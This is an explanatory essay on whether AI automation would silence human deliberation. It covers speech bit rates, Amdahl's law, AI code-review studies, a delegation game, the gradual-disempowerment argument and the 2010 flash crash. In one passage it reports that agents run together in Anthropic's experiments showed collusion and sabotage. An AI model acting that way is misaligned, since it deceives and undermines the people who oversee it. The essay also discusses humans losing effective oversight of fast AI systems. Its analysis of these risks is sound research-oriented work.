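# Would an advanced AI-driven civilization become quiet? Machine coordination and the place of human deliberation

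## The claim and what "quiet" could mean

The idea that an advanced civilization would become quiet is a speculation about where automation leads. On this view, if a society leaves its economy and administration to artificial intelligence, machines will come to settle most questions among themselves, faster than any committee or electorate could. People will stop arguing because it no longer makes a difference, and in the strongest version they will give up most conversation too. The idea comes partly from an old worry about controlling fast machines. The image of a quiet civilization comes from astronomy, where people have long wondered what other civilizations would look like from far away.

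*The Last Conversation*, a Substack essay by ashishjhav1, puts the whole chain together. The author gives no name beyond that handle and labels the essay "Science-Fiction" at the top, but later introduces a passage about brain-decoding research by denying that it is science fiction. The essay offers little evidence, but it lays out the steps in order, so a reader can see which ones the argument depends on.

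### The argument of "The Last Conversation"

The argument starts with electricity. OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws relates a language model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The essay concludes from this work that smarter AI mostly takes more computation, and therefore more energy, so a society that wants smarter AI will keep building power plants. That moves it up the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization uses the power of a planet, Type II that of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later added a formula for the values in between, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, with P in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives 0.73, the figure in the essay. Type I, at 10¹⁶ watts, is about 500 times more.

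The catch, according to the essay, is that generating more power will not get a civilization to Type I. It has to run the planet as a single efficient machine and remove every source of waste and delay, including meetings and votes. Machines therefore coordinate with one another "faster than any meeting, any vote, any argument could keep pace with", and make decisions before anyone could deliberate. Conversation is the last thing to be replaced, because speech carries only about 39 bits a second, by the figure the essay cites, and a civilization that tolerates no inefficiency will find a substitute. In the essay, this is a personal AI model that has learned from everything its owner ever wrote and from readings of the owner's brain. When you think of telling a friend about your day, your model and your friend's model hold the whole exchange in an instant, and each of you gets a short summary.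 Nobody is forced into this; people skip one conversation at a time because it is convenient. The essay presents the result as a loss, because the stumbles and corrections of live talk are how one person knows that another is really there.

Several of these links are weak. A scaling law describes how performance improves with extra computation, but whether anyone pays for that computation depends on prices and policy. The link from energy to efficiency is even weaker. Kardashev's scale measures how much power a civilization uses, regardless of how well it uses it, so a planet that wasted 10¹⁶ watts would still count as Type I. If anything, a society that gets the same work out of less energy has less reason to move up the scale.

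Silence would also save little power. Nine billion human bodies at about 100 watts each use roughly 10¹² watts, a ten-thousandth of the Type I budget, and speech accounts for a small fraction of that. Talk also takes time, but this matters only when something is waiting on it, as a planning decision may wait on a public hearing. Nothing is waiting when two friends discuss their day. The efficiency argument therefore has some force for talk that holds up a decision and almost none for talk that people enjoy for its own sake. For the second kind, the essay's argument has to rest on convenience, which is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

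The argument could drop the astronomy and rest on the more modest premise that competition puts slow decision-makers at a disadvantage, and people are slow. That premise is much easier to believe, and it is the one more cautious writers hold.

### Three kinds of quiet

The essay uses "quiet" sometimes for a planet that looks silent from orbit and sometimes for friends who no longer call each other. Neither meaning covers politics, which falls between the two, so it helps to use three terms.

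*Public quiet* is a decline in public deliberation, in which people openly exchange reasons before a shared decision and can change it by doing so. A consultation that opens after the minister has signed does not count, and neither does a vote that nobody discussed. *Conversational quiet* is a decline in people talking to each other because their AI systems do it for them. *Astronomical quiet* means that a civilization gives off few signals that a distant observer could detect. Astronomers already use the word this way. Centauri Dreams' *new uses for the eschaton* (2025) describes a simple model by the astronomer David Kipping in which a "loud" civilization is highly visible for a fraction of its lifetime and quiet for the rest. The model includes lifetimes and luminosities, but not whether the inhabitants talk to each other.

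Any of the three can occur alone. Eighteenth-century Earth was astronomically quiet because it sent no radio signals, but its people talked and argued in parliaments, pamphlets and coffee houses. Under a dictatorship, people may gossip all day without any effect on the budget, which is public quiet without conversational quiet. If software arranged everyone's dinners and sent their birthday greetings, and people spent the time they saved at town meetings, conversation would decline while public argument grew. A planet whose inhabitants never spoke could still give off strong radar signals and waste heat. Evidence for one kind of quiet is therefore weak evidence for the others. A survey showing that people phone their friends less, for example, would be little help in predicting the future of parliaments.

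People can also lose their place in a conversation while the total amount of talk grows. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described visiting Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI programs. Clark found tens of thousands of them posting about security holes, cryptocurrency scams and what it is like to have one's underlying model swapped for another. Clark expects much of the internet to feel like a room full of strangers deep in talk that people cannot follow, and expects people to send in translation programs as their emissaries.

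### Agents, advice and delegation

The machines in all these pictures are AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, such as searching, negotiating or buying, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build an agent by giving a general-purpose model access to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, which let it plan and act with much less human help. An agent may also hand tasks on to other agents, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for.

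Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else, with or without the power to take it back. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong for users, defines it more narrowly as the transfer of "task execution authority" to a system. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, hold that it involves responsibility and accountability as well as the task. Advice transfers none of these. A mortgage recommended by a chatbot still needs a person to sign it, whereas one handled by an agent with authority to sign goes through unless a person intervenes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) makes the same distinction about harm, which chatbots often cause when people act on their output and agents can cause directly.

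Effective review means human checking with enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Without it, advice becomes delegation, possibly without anyone having chosen it. A manager who approves each recommendation after two seconds, for example, is taking advice only on paper. Long chains make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from organization theory the term "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. When one agent instructs a second and the second instructs a third, a small misunderstanding of what the principal wanted can pass down the whole chain because no agent stops to question it.

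The capability for machine coordination had advanced a long way by late 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that a team of 1,000 agents, working through a shared database, reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had produced the first complete proof of this kind in September.

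The payments company Visa sent 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Wahba also cites survey findings that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle the transaction. Over the Black Friday weekend, the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, which cites reporting in the *New York Times*. Stripe's total payments over the same period a year earlier were $40 billion, two thousand times as much. Stripe's head of economic research responded that the technology was three months old and that its users seemed to be coming back. That is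 a fair reply, since low sales in the first season are weak evidence of how much agents will buy in later years.

What Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability is probably part of the reason agents can handle Fermat's Last Theorem but struggle to buy a television. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. No program can certify that a television suits its buyer, and many of Visa's agents went wrong because they misread preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether the set had to work for gaming. Answers to the questions people deliberate about in public are even harder to check. In a dispute over how to divide a city's budget, for example, the parties disagree about what would count as a correct answer. If delegation depended only on ease of checking, politics would be among the last things people delegated to agents.

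### Earlier versions of the worry

Speed also drives delegation. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the classic statement about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Machines work faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. Their criticism, though possible all along, then comes too late to matter. Wiener compares this to a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

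An off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compares this to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because his nerves do not signal the position of his limbs. In a second example, a bottle factory is instructed to maximize output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is ample time for a person to act, but the information reached the owner too slowly to keep up with production.

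Wiener's argument adds a mechanism that *The Last Conversation* lacks. A machine could act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before it is done. It need not be cleverer than its owner, hostile, or part of a perfected planet to do this. Speed and irrevocability both matter, because people can interrupt a slow action and can still correct a reversible one afterwards. Nothing in the argument implies that people would fall silent. Critics could still be loud in a society that is quiet in the sense that public argument no longer changes anything.

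Wiener leaves open why people would put up with it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points to competition. Present institutions assume that oversight at human speed is good enough. The company's researchers expect some institutions to become mixtures of people and agents, and others to become agent-only wherever agents are faster or cheaper. Dealings between agents could outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well. This is one route to what researchers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small replacements rather than a sudden takeover. When Anthropic's researchers ran groups of agents together, they saw coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. These results are worrying for safety, and they also fit poorly with the essay's frictionless civilization, because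 they suggest that an institution without people might still be full of conflict.

### What would have to be true

The full claim needs every premise below, but the premises are not equally important. Most of them apply only if the first is true, whereas human politics could be just as quiet even if the fifth were false.

1. Machines decide so much faster than people that waiting for a person becomes expensive, and whoever bears the expense hands the decision over without keeping effective review.
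2. The handover lasts. Where machines have already taken over, as in financial trading, people have neither pulled decisions back nor moved their arguments to the rules that the machines follow.
3. AI agents can bargain for their principals well enough to settle real conflicts of interest.
4. As agents take over the arranging and settling, people talk less, and no new kinds of talk fill the gap.
5. A civilization that works this way gives off few signals that anyone could detect across interstellar distances.
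6. People go on accepting decisions they had no part in, so that institutions either keep their legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions as distinct from the power to do so, or manage without it.
7. No law, institution or technical design keeps human deliberation in charge of the fast systems once they are running.

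## Why speed pushes people out of decisions

Whether waiting for a person becomes a serious drawback depends on how much slower people are than machines and on which parts of a decision take the most time. Commonly cited figures mostly measure how much information a person can take in or put out each second, which is a poor guide to how long anyone waits for a decision.

### How fast people and machines are

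The figure of 39 bits a second in *The Last Conversation* comes from a linguistics study by Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in their native languages, 17 languages in all, and counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a syllable that could equally well have been any of 32 carries 5 bits. They estimated the bits per syllable from separate written collections, by measuring how hard each language's syllables are to predict from the preceding syllable in the word. Multiplying the two numbers gives bits per second. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits on average and a Vietnamese one 8.0, but speakers of languages with less information per syllable say more syllables per second. The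 resulting rate averages 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

Readers of *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019), a Language Log post about Coupé and colleagues' paper, complained that the sample omits several of the world's largest language families and that information, as the paper measures it, has nothing to do with meaning. The sample does omit those families, which weakens any claim about all human languages. On meaning, Coupé and colleagues had already compared their measure with one based on how much each language conveys per syllable when telling the same story, and the two correlated at 0.91. That supports using the measure to compare languages, but bits still don't measure whether a sentence was worth hearing.

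In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put human behaviour in general at only about 10 bits a second. A typist who manages 120 words a minute makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. By the same method, a lecturer speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13, a third of what Coupé and colleagues found for reading aloud. The lecturer talks more slowly, but much of the difference comes from how much context is used to predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues use only the preceding syllable, whereas the estimate of 1 bit per character is based on a reader who uses all the preceding text.

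Other activities have similar rates. Someone who studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. Champions at memorising binary digits reach 5 bits a second, and a professional player of the computer game StarCraft reaches about 10. The rate for reading is 28 to 45 bits a second, and for recognising objects it is up to 50, so "10 bits" is best read as an order of magnitude.

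Many people find the number insulting, and Zheng and Meister answer several objections to it. If photographic memory existed, people who had it would win memory championships, but the actual champions take in only 5 to 18 bits a second. The rich detail people seem to see everywhere in a scene is largely an illusion, since the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze. These replies are convincing, but the answer on unconscious processing is weaker because it rests on a few worked examples and on the lack of any good proposal for how large amounts of information could enter the mind unnoticed.

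A more serious limitation is that, by design, the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so it requires a task with a known outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, illustrates this with the typist, for whom pressing a different key counts as information but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister leave out dancing and dreaming because neither is a task with a known outcome. In a negotiation, a hesitation before "yes" may decide the deal, and nobody can say beforehand whether to count it as signal or noise.

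Machine output can be measured on the same scale. As a round figure, one copy of a commercial language model produces 100 tokens a second, and a token is a word fragment of about four English characters. At 1 bit per character, that makes 400 bits a second, 40 times the typist's rate and 30 times the lecturer's. Some systems run much faster, and an operator can run thousands of copies side by side, so the gap in total output depends on how much operators are willing to spend. But a single copy's lead over a single person is smaller than the claim that machines outrun "any meeting, any vote" would suggest.

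Lawmaking is slow for reasons other than how fast people read and type. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. If a law of that kind runs to 100,000 words, or about half a million characters, the typist could copy it in 14 hours, and a legislator could read it in three to five hours at the rates Zheng and Meister list. Nearly all of the 40 months went on other things, such as drafting, negotiating between governments and parliament, translating, and waiting for the next scheduled vote.

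Bandwidth, the amount of information that gets through per second, is different from delay, the time between asking a question and getting an answer. A manager's yes or no is a single bit that could be delivered in a tenth of a second, but if the manager is asleep, it takes eight hours. Hiring a night manager would shorten that delay, but teaching the current one to read faster would not. Adding members to a committee raises its bandwidth but usually lengthens its delay.

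Speed is also different from quality of judgment. A jury may sit for four days to produce one bit, guilty or not guilty, which is about three millionths of a bit per second. A coin toss produces one bit in a second but would be a worse way to reach a verdict. Comparing bits per second therefore tells us little about whether to hand a decision to a machine. That depends on how much harm the delay does and whether the machine's judgment is good enough to justify deciding sooner.

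How much a delay matters also depends on how people design the environment. Zheng and Meister write that engineers built roads and intersections for people, who process 10 bits a second. They expect engineers to rebuild the roads for machines running at kilobits a second after the last human driver retires, and they advise people to keep off them. StarCraft tournament organisers did the opposite and slowed the robots to a rate of action that people can sustain. Whoever runs the road or the tournament decides which of these happens, and the speed gap alone doesn't determine that choice.

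### The limit a human step sets

Suppose that a decision passes through some steps that machines do and some that people do. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the relevant argument in 1967 about computers that split a calculation among many processors, and it works just as well for offices. Call the original time 1 and let h be the share of it that people take. Machines speed up everything else by a factor k. The human part still takes h, the rest now takes (1 − h)/k, and the whole process runs faster by

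speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

With k = 1,000, the speedup is about 5 when h = 0.2 and about 48 when h = 0.02. The speedup cannot exceed 1/h, however large k becomes.

| Human share of the original time | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Engineers usually read this as a warning against expecting too much from faster machines. It also explains why people come under pressure. Suppose a building permit needs ten days of work, two of them from a human official. Machines that are 1,000 times faster cut the other eight days to under 12 minutes, so the official now accounts for more than 99% of the remaining time. Making the machines another ten times faster would save about ten minutes, while getting the official to finish in one day would save a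 day. Anyone asked to speed up the process will therefore look at the official, even if the official works as quickly and as well as before.

The formula assumes that the human work stays the same and that nothing overlaps. Both assumptions can fail, in opposite directions. Fast machines may send the official more permits, or longer ones, which adds to the human work. Alternatively, the office may approve routine cases automatically and send the official only the doubtful ones. That greatly reduces human time and may still leave effective review in place, provided somebody has a sound way to identify doubtful cases. The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone is waiting for the result.

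### Programmers as a test case

Programming is a good place to check this because programmers took up AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. Programmers usually change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

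They reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He et al. attribute a factor of about 1.5 to individual AI use. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot separate AI's effect on it from other causes.

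The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company responded by handing much of the reviewing to AI as well. The share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that drew at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment held steady at about half. By the end, a typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

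Waiting times followed a similar course. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first draft to completion, and that threshold then fell. For changes that drew a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Waits fell overall because the company sent a smaller share of its work through human reviewers, who had not become faster.

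This is what we would expect from Amdahl's formula, with two qualifications. First, human review at this company shrank as a share of changes but grew in absolute terms. Given the growth in volume, about 1.7 times as many changes drew a written human comment at the end as at the start, before AI arrived. Second, a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the falling share of changes with comments shows thinner review but does not prove that reviewers had stopped checking.

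It is hard to say what the company lost by this. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had caught few problems. Or perhaps the damage is slower and a count of reversals would miss it, as when nobody at the company understands the code any longer. The study by He and colleagues rules out only a sudden drop in quality. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

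Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code reaches users. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, they matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone on a task, increased lines of code about 17-fold and commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

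They explain the shrinkage by what economists call weak links. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Zero would mean that they combine only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to shoes. The standard formula for such a stage is

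Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where X is the code coming in, H the human effort, a the weight on the code, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. For illustration, weight the two inputs equally and start both at 1, so that output is also 1. If AI now supplies unlimited code and human effort stays the same, output rises to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. An infinite amount of code buys 26% more finished work.

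Amdahl's law is a special case of this formula, with ρ = −1 and an elasticity of 0.5. With the same equal weights, output could double under Amdahl's law, so the human bottleneck in software appears to be tighter than the law implies. One plausible reason is that the pieces of work reaching the human step get larger. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

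Customers may also be a bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not yet found them, and it is unclear from the data which. If customers had not yet found them, customers' attention is another human step that software firms cannot speed up by reorganising their own work.

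The comparison is observational and covers mostly public projects, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The tools have also improved since. Better agents could take over reviewing and releasing too, which would narrow the gap between code and releases. That would fit the theory, because the gap gives firms a reason to automate the later stages. Still, the findings count against the simplest version of the speed argument. If a firm that writes 17 times as much code has only 30% more to release, it loses far less by waiting for a human reviewer than the speed of its machines suggests.

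### What competition adds

Neither study measured competition. The company in He and colleagues' study doubled its output because an executive asked for it, and no rival appears in the data. An invented game between two firms illustrates what rivalry could add. Each firm either has people review its AI systems' decisions or delegates those decisions without review. The expected cost of the errors that a reviewer would have caught is e. In each cell, the first number is our firm's profit and the second is its rival's.

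| | Rival reviews | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Our firm reviews** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − e |
| **Our firm delegates** | 4 − e, 1 | 2 − e, 2 − e |

If the rival reviews, our firm gets 3 by reviewing and 4 − e by delegating. If the rival delegates, our firm gets 1 by reviewing and 2 − e by delegating. In both cases, delegating is better when e is less than 1. The rival faces the same choice, so below that threshold both firms delegate and each earns 2 − e, although each would earn 3 if both reviewed. If e is 0.5, for instance, each earns 1.5 instead of 3. When e is greater than 1, reviewing is better whatever the rival does, so both firms keep their reviewers without any agreement or law.

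The trap depends largely on the assumption that two delegating firms earn only 2 each even if their systems never make a mistake. This is reasonable if speed mainly helps a firm take customers from a slower one, because once both are fast, both have paid for speed and neither has gained customers. (At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in under a year.) If delegation made both firms much more productive, so that each earned 5 − e, there would be no trap as long as errors cost little. Both firms would delegate because both would be better off. The table leaves out customers, who may benefit from a race that is bad for the firms, for example through lower prices, or may be worse off if they suffer from the errors.

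If a firm bears only a quarter of the cost of its errors, and customers or bystanders bear the rest, it will delegate until e reaches 4. A firm may also misjudge e. The company's count of merged pull requests showed that output had risen but not that review had become less thorough, and damage that takes years to appear has little effect on this year's decision. Both problems push firms to delegate when a full accounting would favour review.

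Firms also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose that each firm agrees to review for as long as the other does and to delegate for good after the first breach. A firm earns 3 a year while both keep the deal. If it breaks the deal, it earns 4 − e that year and 2 − e in every later year. If a firm values next year's profit at d times this year's, keeping the deal is worthwhile when d is at least (1 − e)/2. Even if errors cost nothing, the firms need only value next year's profit half as much as this year's, which is a modest requirement. It is harder for each firm to tell whether the other is really reviewing, because a two-second approval and a careful one leave the same record, and harder still when there are twenty firms to monitor instead of two.

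On this account, competition drives people out of decisions where speed wins customers and errors either cost the firm little or take a long time to appear. Writing marketing copy probably fits this description, but operating a nuclear plant does not, because a single unreviewed error could ruin its owner. In most public decisions, there is no rival to take over from a slow decision-maker. A town council that takes six months over a zoning plan may lose some businesses to a faster neighbor over many years, but it still governs the town.

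### Gradual disempowerment

Governments can change the payoffs in such a game, for instance by making firms pay for their errors. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that delegation would weaken governments' reasons for looking after people.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and states serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the paper puts more weight on the fact that economies and states need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaces human labour and thought, the need fades, and deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike has no force when nobody needs the workers. This can happen simply because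 firms, officials and consumers keep choosing machines that are better or cheaper, even if no AI system seeks power.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind firms that give it up, which is the delegation game with many players. Other pressures have little to do with speed. Training a person takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for human workers, but they have few such obligations for AI systems. People who expect a machine to take over a job also stop training for it, so fewer people can do the work and the machine becomes more necessary.

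In their simplified model, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. The early rise fits Amdahl's law, because while a human step limits the whole process, the people who perform it are valuable and can charge accordingly. The bottleneck frustrates employers but gives these workers bargaining power, which they lose once it is removed.

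Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people direct a shrinking share of economic activity, even though investments or state payments may make them richer than they are today. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is more relevant to a quiet society because it could look like prosperity.

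A similar argument applies to the state. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which get their money from oil or similar sources and depend less on their people. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and officials can apply a harsh rule gently, but automating their work would remove much of that discretion. States also compete with each other, so they have a motive to automate, much as firms do. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Such a state would come very close to public quiet, even though its citizens would still argue and vote.

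They also doubt that changes in one part of society could fix the problems in another. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their livelihood when it no longer needed their taxes, so the economic remedy would put more strain on politics. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

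All this is argument, since no one has measured a state that has taken this path. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while continuing to tax its citizens heavily. Institutions that exist before the new income arrives may survive it, at least if they keep some of their old dependence on citizens. That possibility matters for democracies that might automate their governments, because they already have such institutions.

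Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises another objection to the theory in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driver and people as onlookers. In these scenarios, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts the process. Historically, though, people have resisted. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters, whose demands included rules on AI, struck in 2023 and won some of those rules. The professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

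Jedlička also expects adoption to be uneven, because the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions. That makes a patchwork more likely than a "global and permanent" loss of human influence. Expectations can also change outcomes, as when a rumour that a bank is failing brings the bank down. A forecast that people will lose control may frighten enough of them into preventing it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it has done what people fear.

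Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Kulveit and colleagues. The most explicit assumption of unhindered progress that Jedlička quotes, a model with "no external disruptions", comes from a different paper, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use the money to shape policy and opinion, and that governments equipped with AI could head off unrest before it became dangerous. Jedlička is right, though, that they say little about organised conflict. They explain how resistance might fail, but their argument requires it to fail permanently and nearly everywhere.

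Jedlička's criticism gives no reason to doubt that firms and states will feel pressure to delegate, and Jedlička concedes that the gradual path could hold for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The historical cases of machine-breaking are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works, since by Jedlička's own account the direct effects were often short-lived.

We can't be confident that the process would be smooth and irreversible. A society where screenwriters strike, towns fight over data centres and parties campaign against automation is noisy, even if the machines keep advancing. Some countries may keep people in charge of more decisions. This would slow them down, but they could even benefit if unreviewed errors turn out to do enough damage elsewhere. Whether they can keep resisting depends a good deal on timing, and on this point the two accounts are more compatible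 than Jedlička suggests. A strike works while the employer still needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, resistance has its best chance while everything else still has to wait for people, which is also when the pressure to remove them is greatest.

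## What happened when financial trading moved to machines

Finance is the closest we have to a real test of whether automation makes a society quiet. For over a century, Chicago traders set the prices of wheat, cattle and later share indices by shouting at each other. Computers now do nearly all of this work, much faster than anyone can follow, and most of the trading floors have closed. If handing fast decisions to machines permanently ends human argument, trading is one of the first places we should see it.

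### From the pit to the order book

Traders called the old system open outcry. They stood on the steps of a sunken ring, the pit, and shouted the price and quantity they wanted. They also used hand signals to give the same information over the noise. A palm facing the trader's body meant buying, a palm facing out meant selling, and the fingers gave the numbers. Anyone in the pit could accept by shouting or signalling back. Each trader then wrote the deal on a card, and clerks later matched the cards.

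An electronic exchange replaces the pit with a list called the order book. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and waits in the book until somebody meets it. A market order takes the best price available at once. The exchange's program ranks orders by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. Suppose one seller offers 100 shares at $10.02, a second then offers 200 at the same price, and a third offers 300 at $10.05. A market order to buy 250 shares gets all 100 of the first seller's and 150 of the second's. The next buyer who wants 100 shares gets the last 50 at $10.02 and pays $10.05 for the other 50. The price has risen three cents without any news, because nobody was offering shares between those two prices.

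*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) explains that the Chicago exchange company CME Group uses this price-then-time rule for the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 share index. CME introduced the E-mini in 1997 as an electronic-only product, and the trading pits survived for another 18 years. By February 2015 the pits handled 1% of the company's futures volume, and CME announced that it would close most of them. Futures traders were disappointed but not surprised, according to Reuters' *CME Group to close most open-outcry futures trading pits* (2015). CME Group (2015) later set the last day for 6 July. The Chicago pits for options, and one for S&P 500 futures, stayed open. The company closed its New York floor at the end of 2016.

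Little of the shouting in the trading pits was deliberation. A shouted bid gives a price and a quantity but no reasons, and a computer can send the same message more cheaply. Much of what people credited to the traders also came from the rules of the market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders made random bids, subject only to a ban on loss-making trades. They captured nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as human traders did. That helps explain why exchanges could automate so thoroughly, and it suggests that the closing of the pits is weak evidence about institutions whose members have to persuade each other.

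### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated. Their staffs' joint report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, traces the crash to 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous and a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went.

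The program followed that instruction exactly, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, and this created a feedback loop. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell large amounts very quickly and hold little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, whose combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. This raised volume although few new buyers had arrived, and because the fund company's program sold a fixed share of volume, it sold twice as fast when volume doubled.

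In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1%. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. A safeguard in the exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The pause covered only the futures contract, and the trouble in shares continued. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, went through in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

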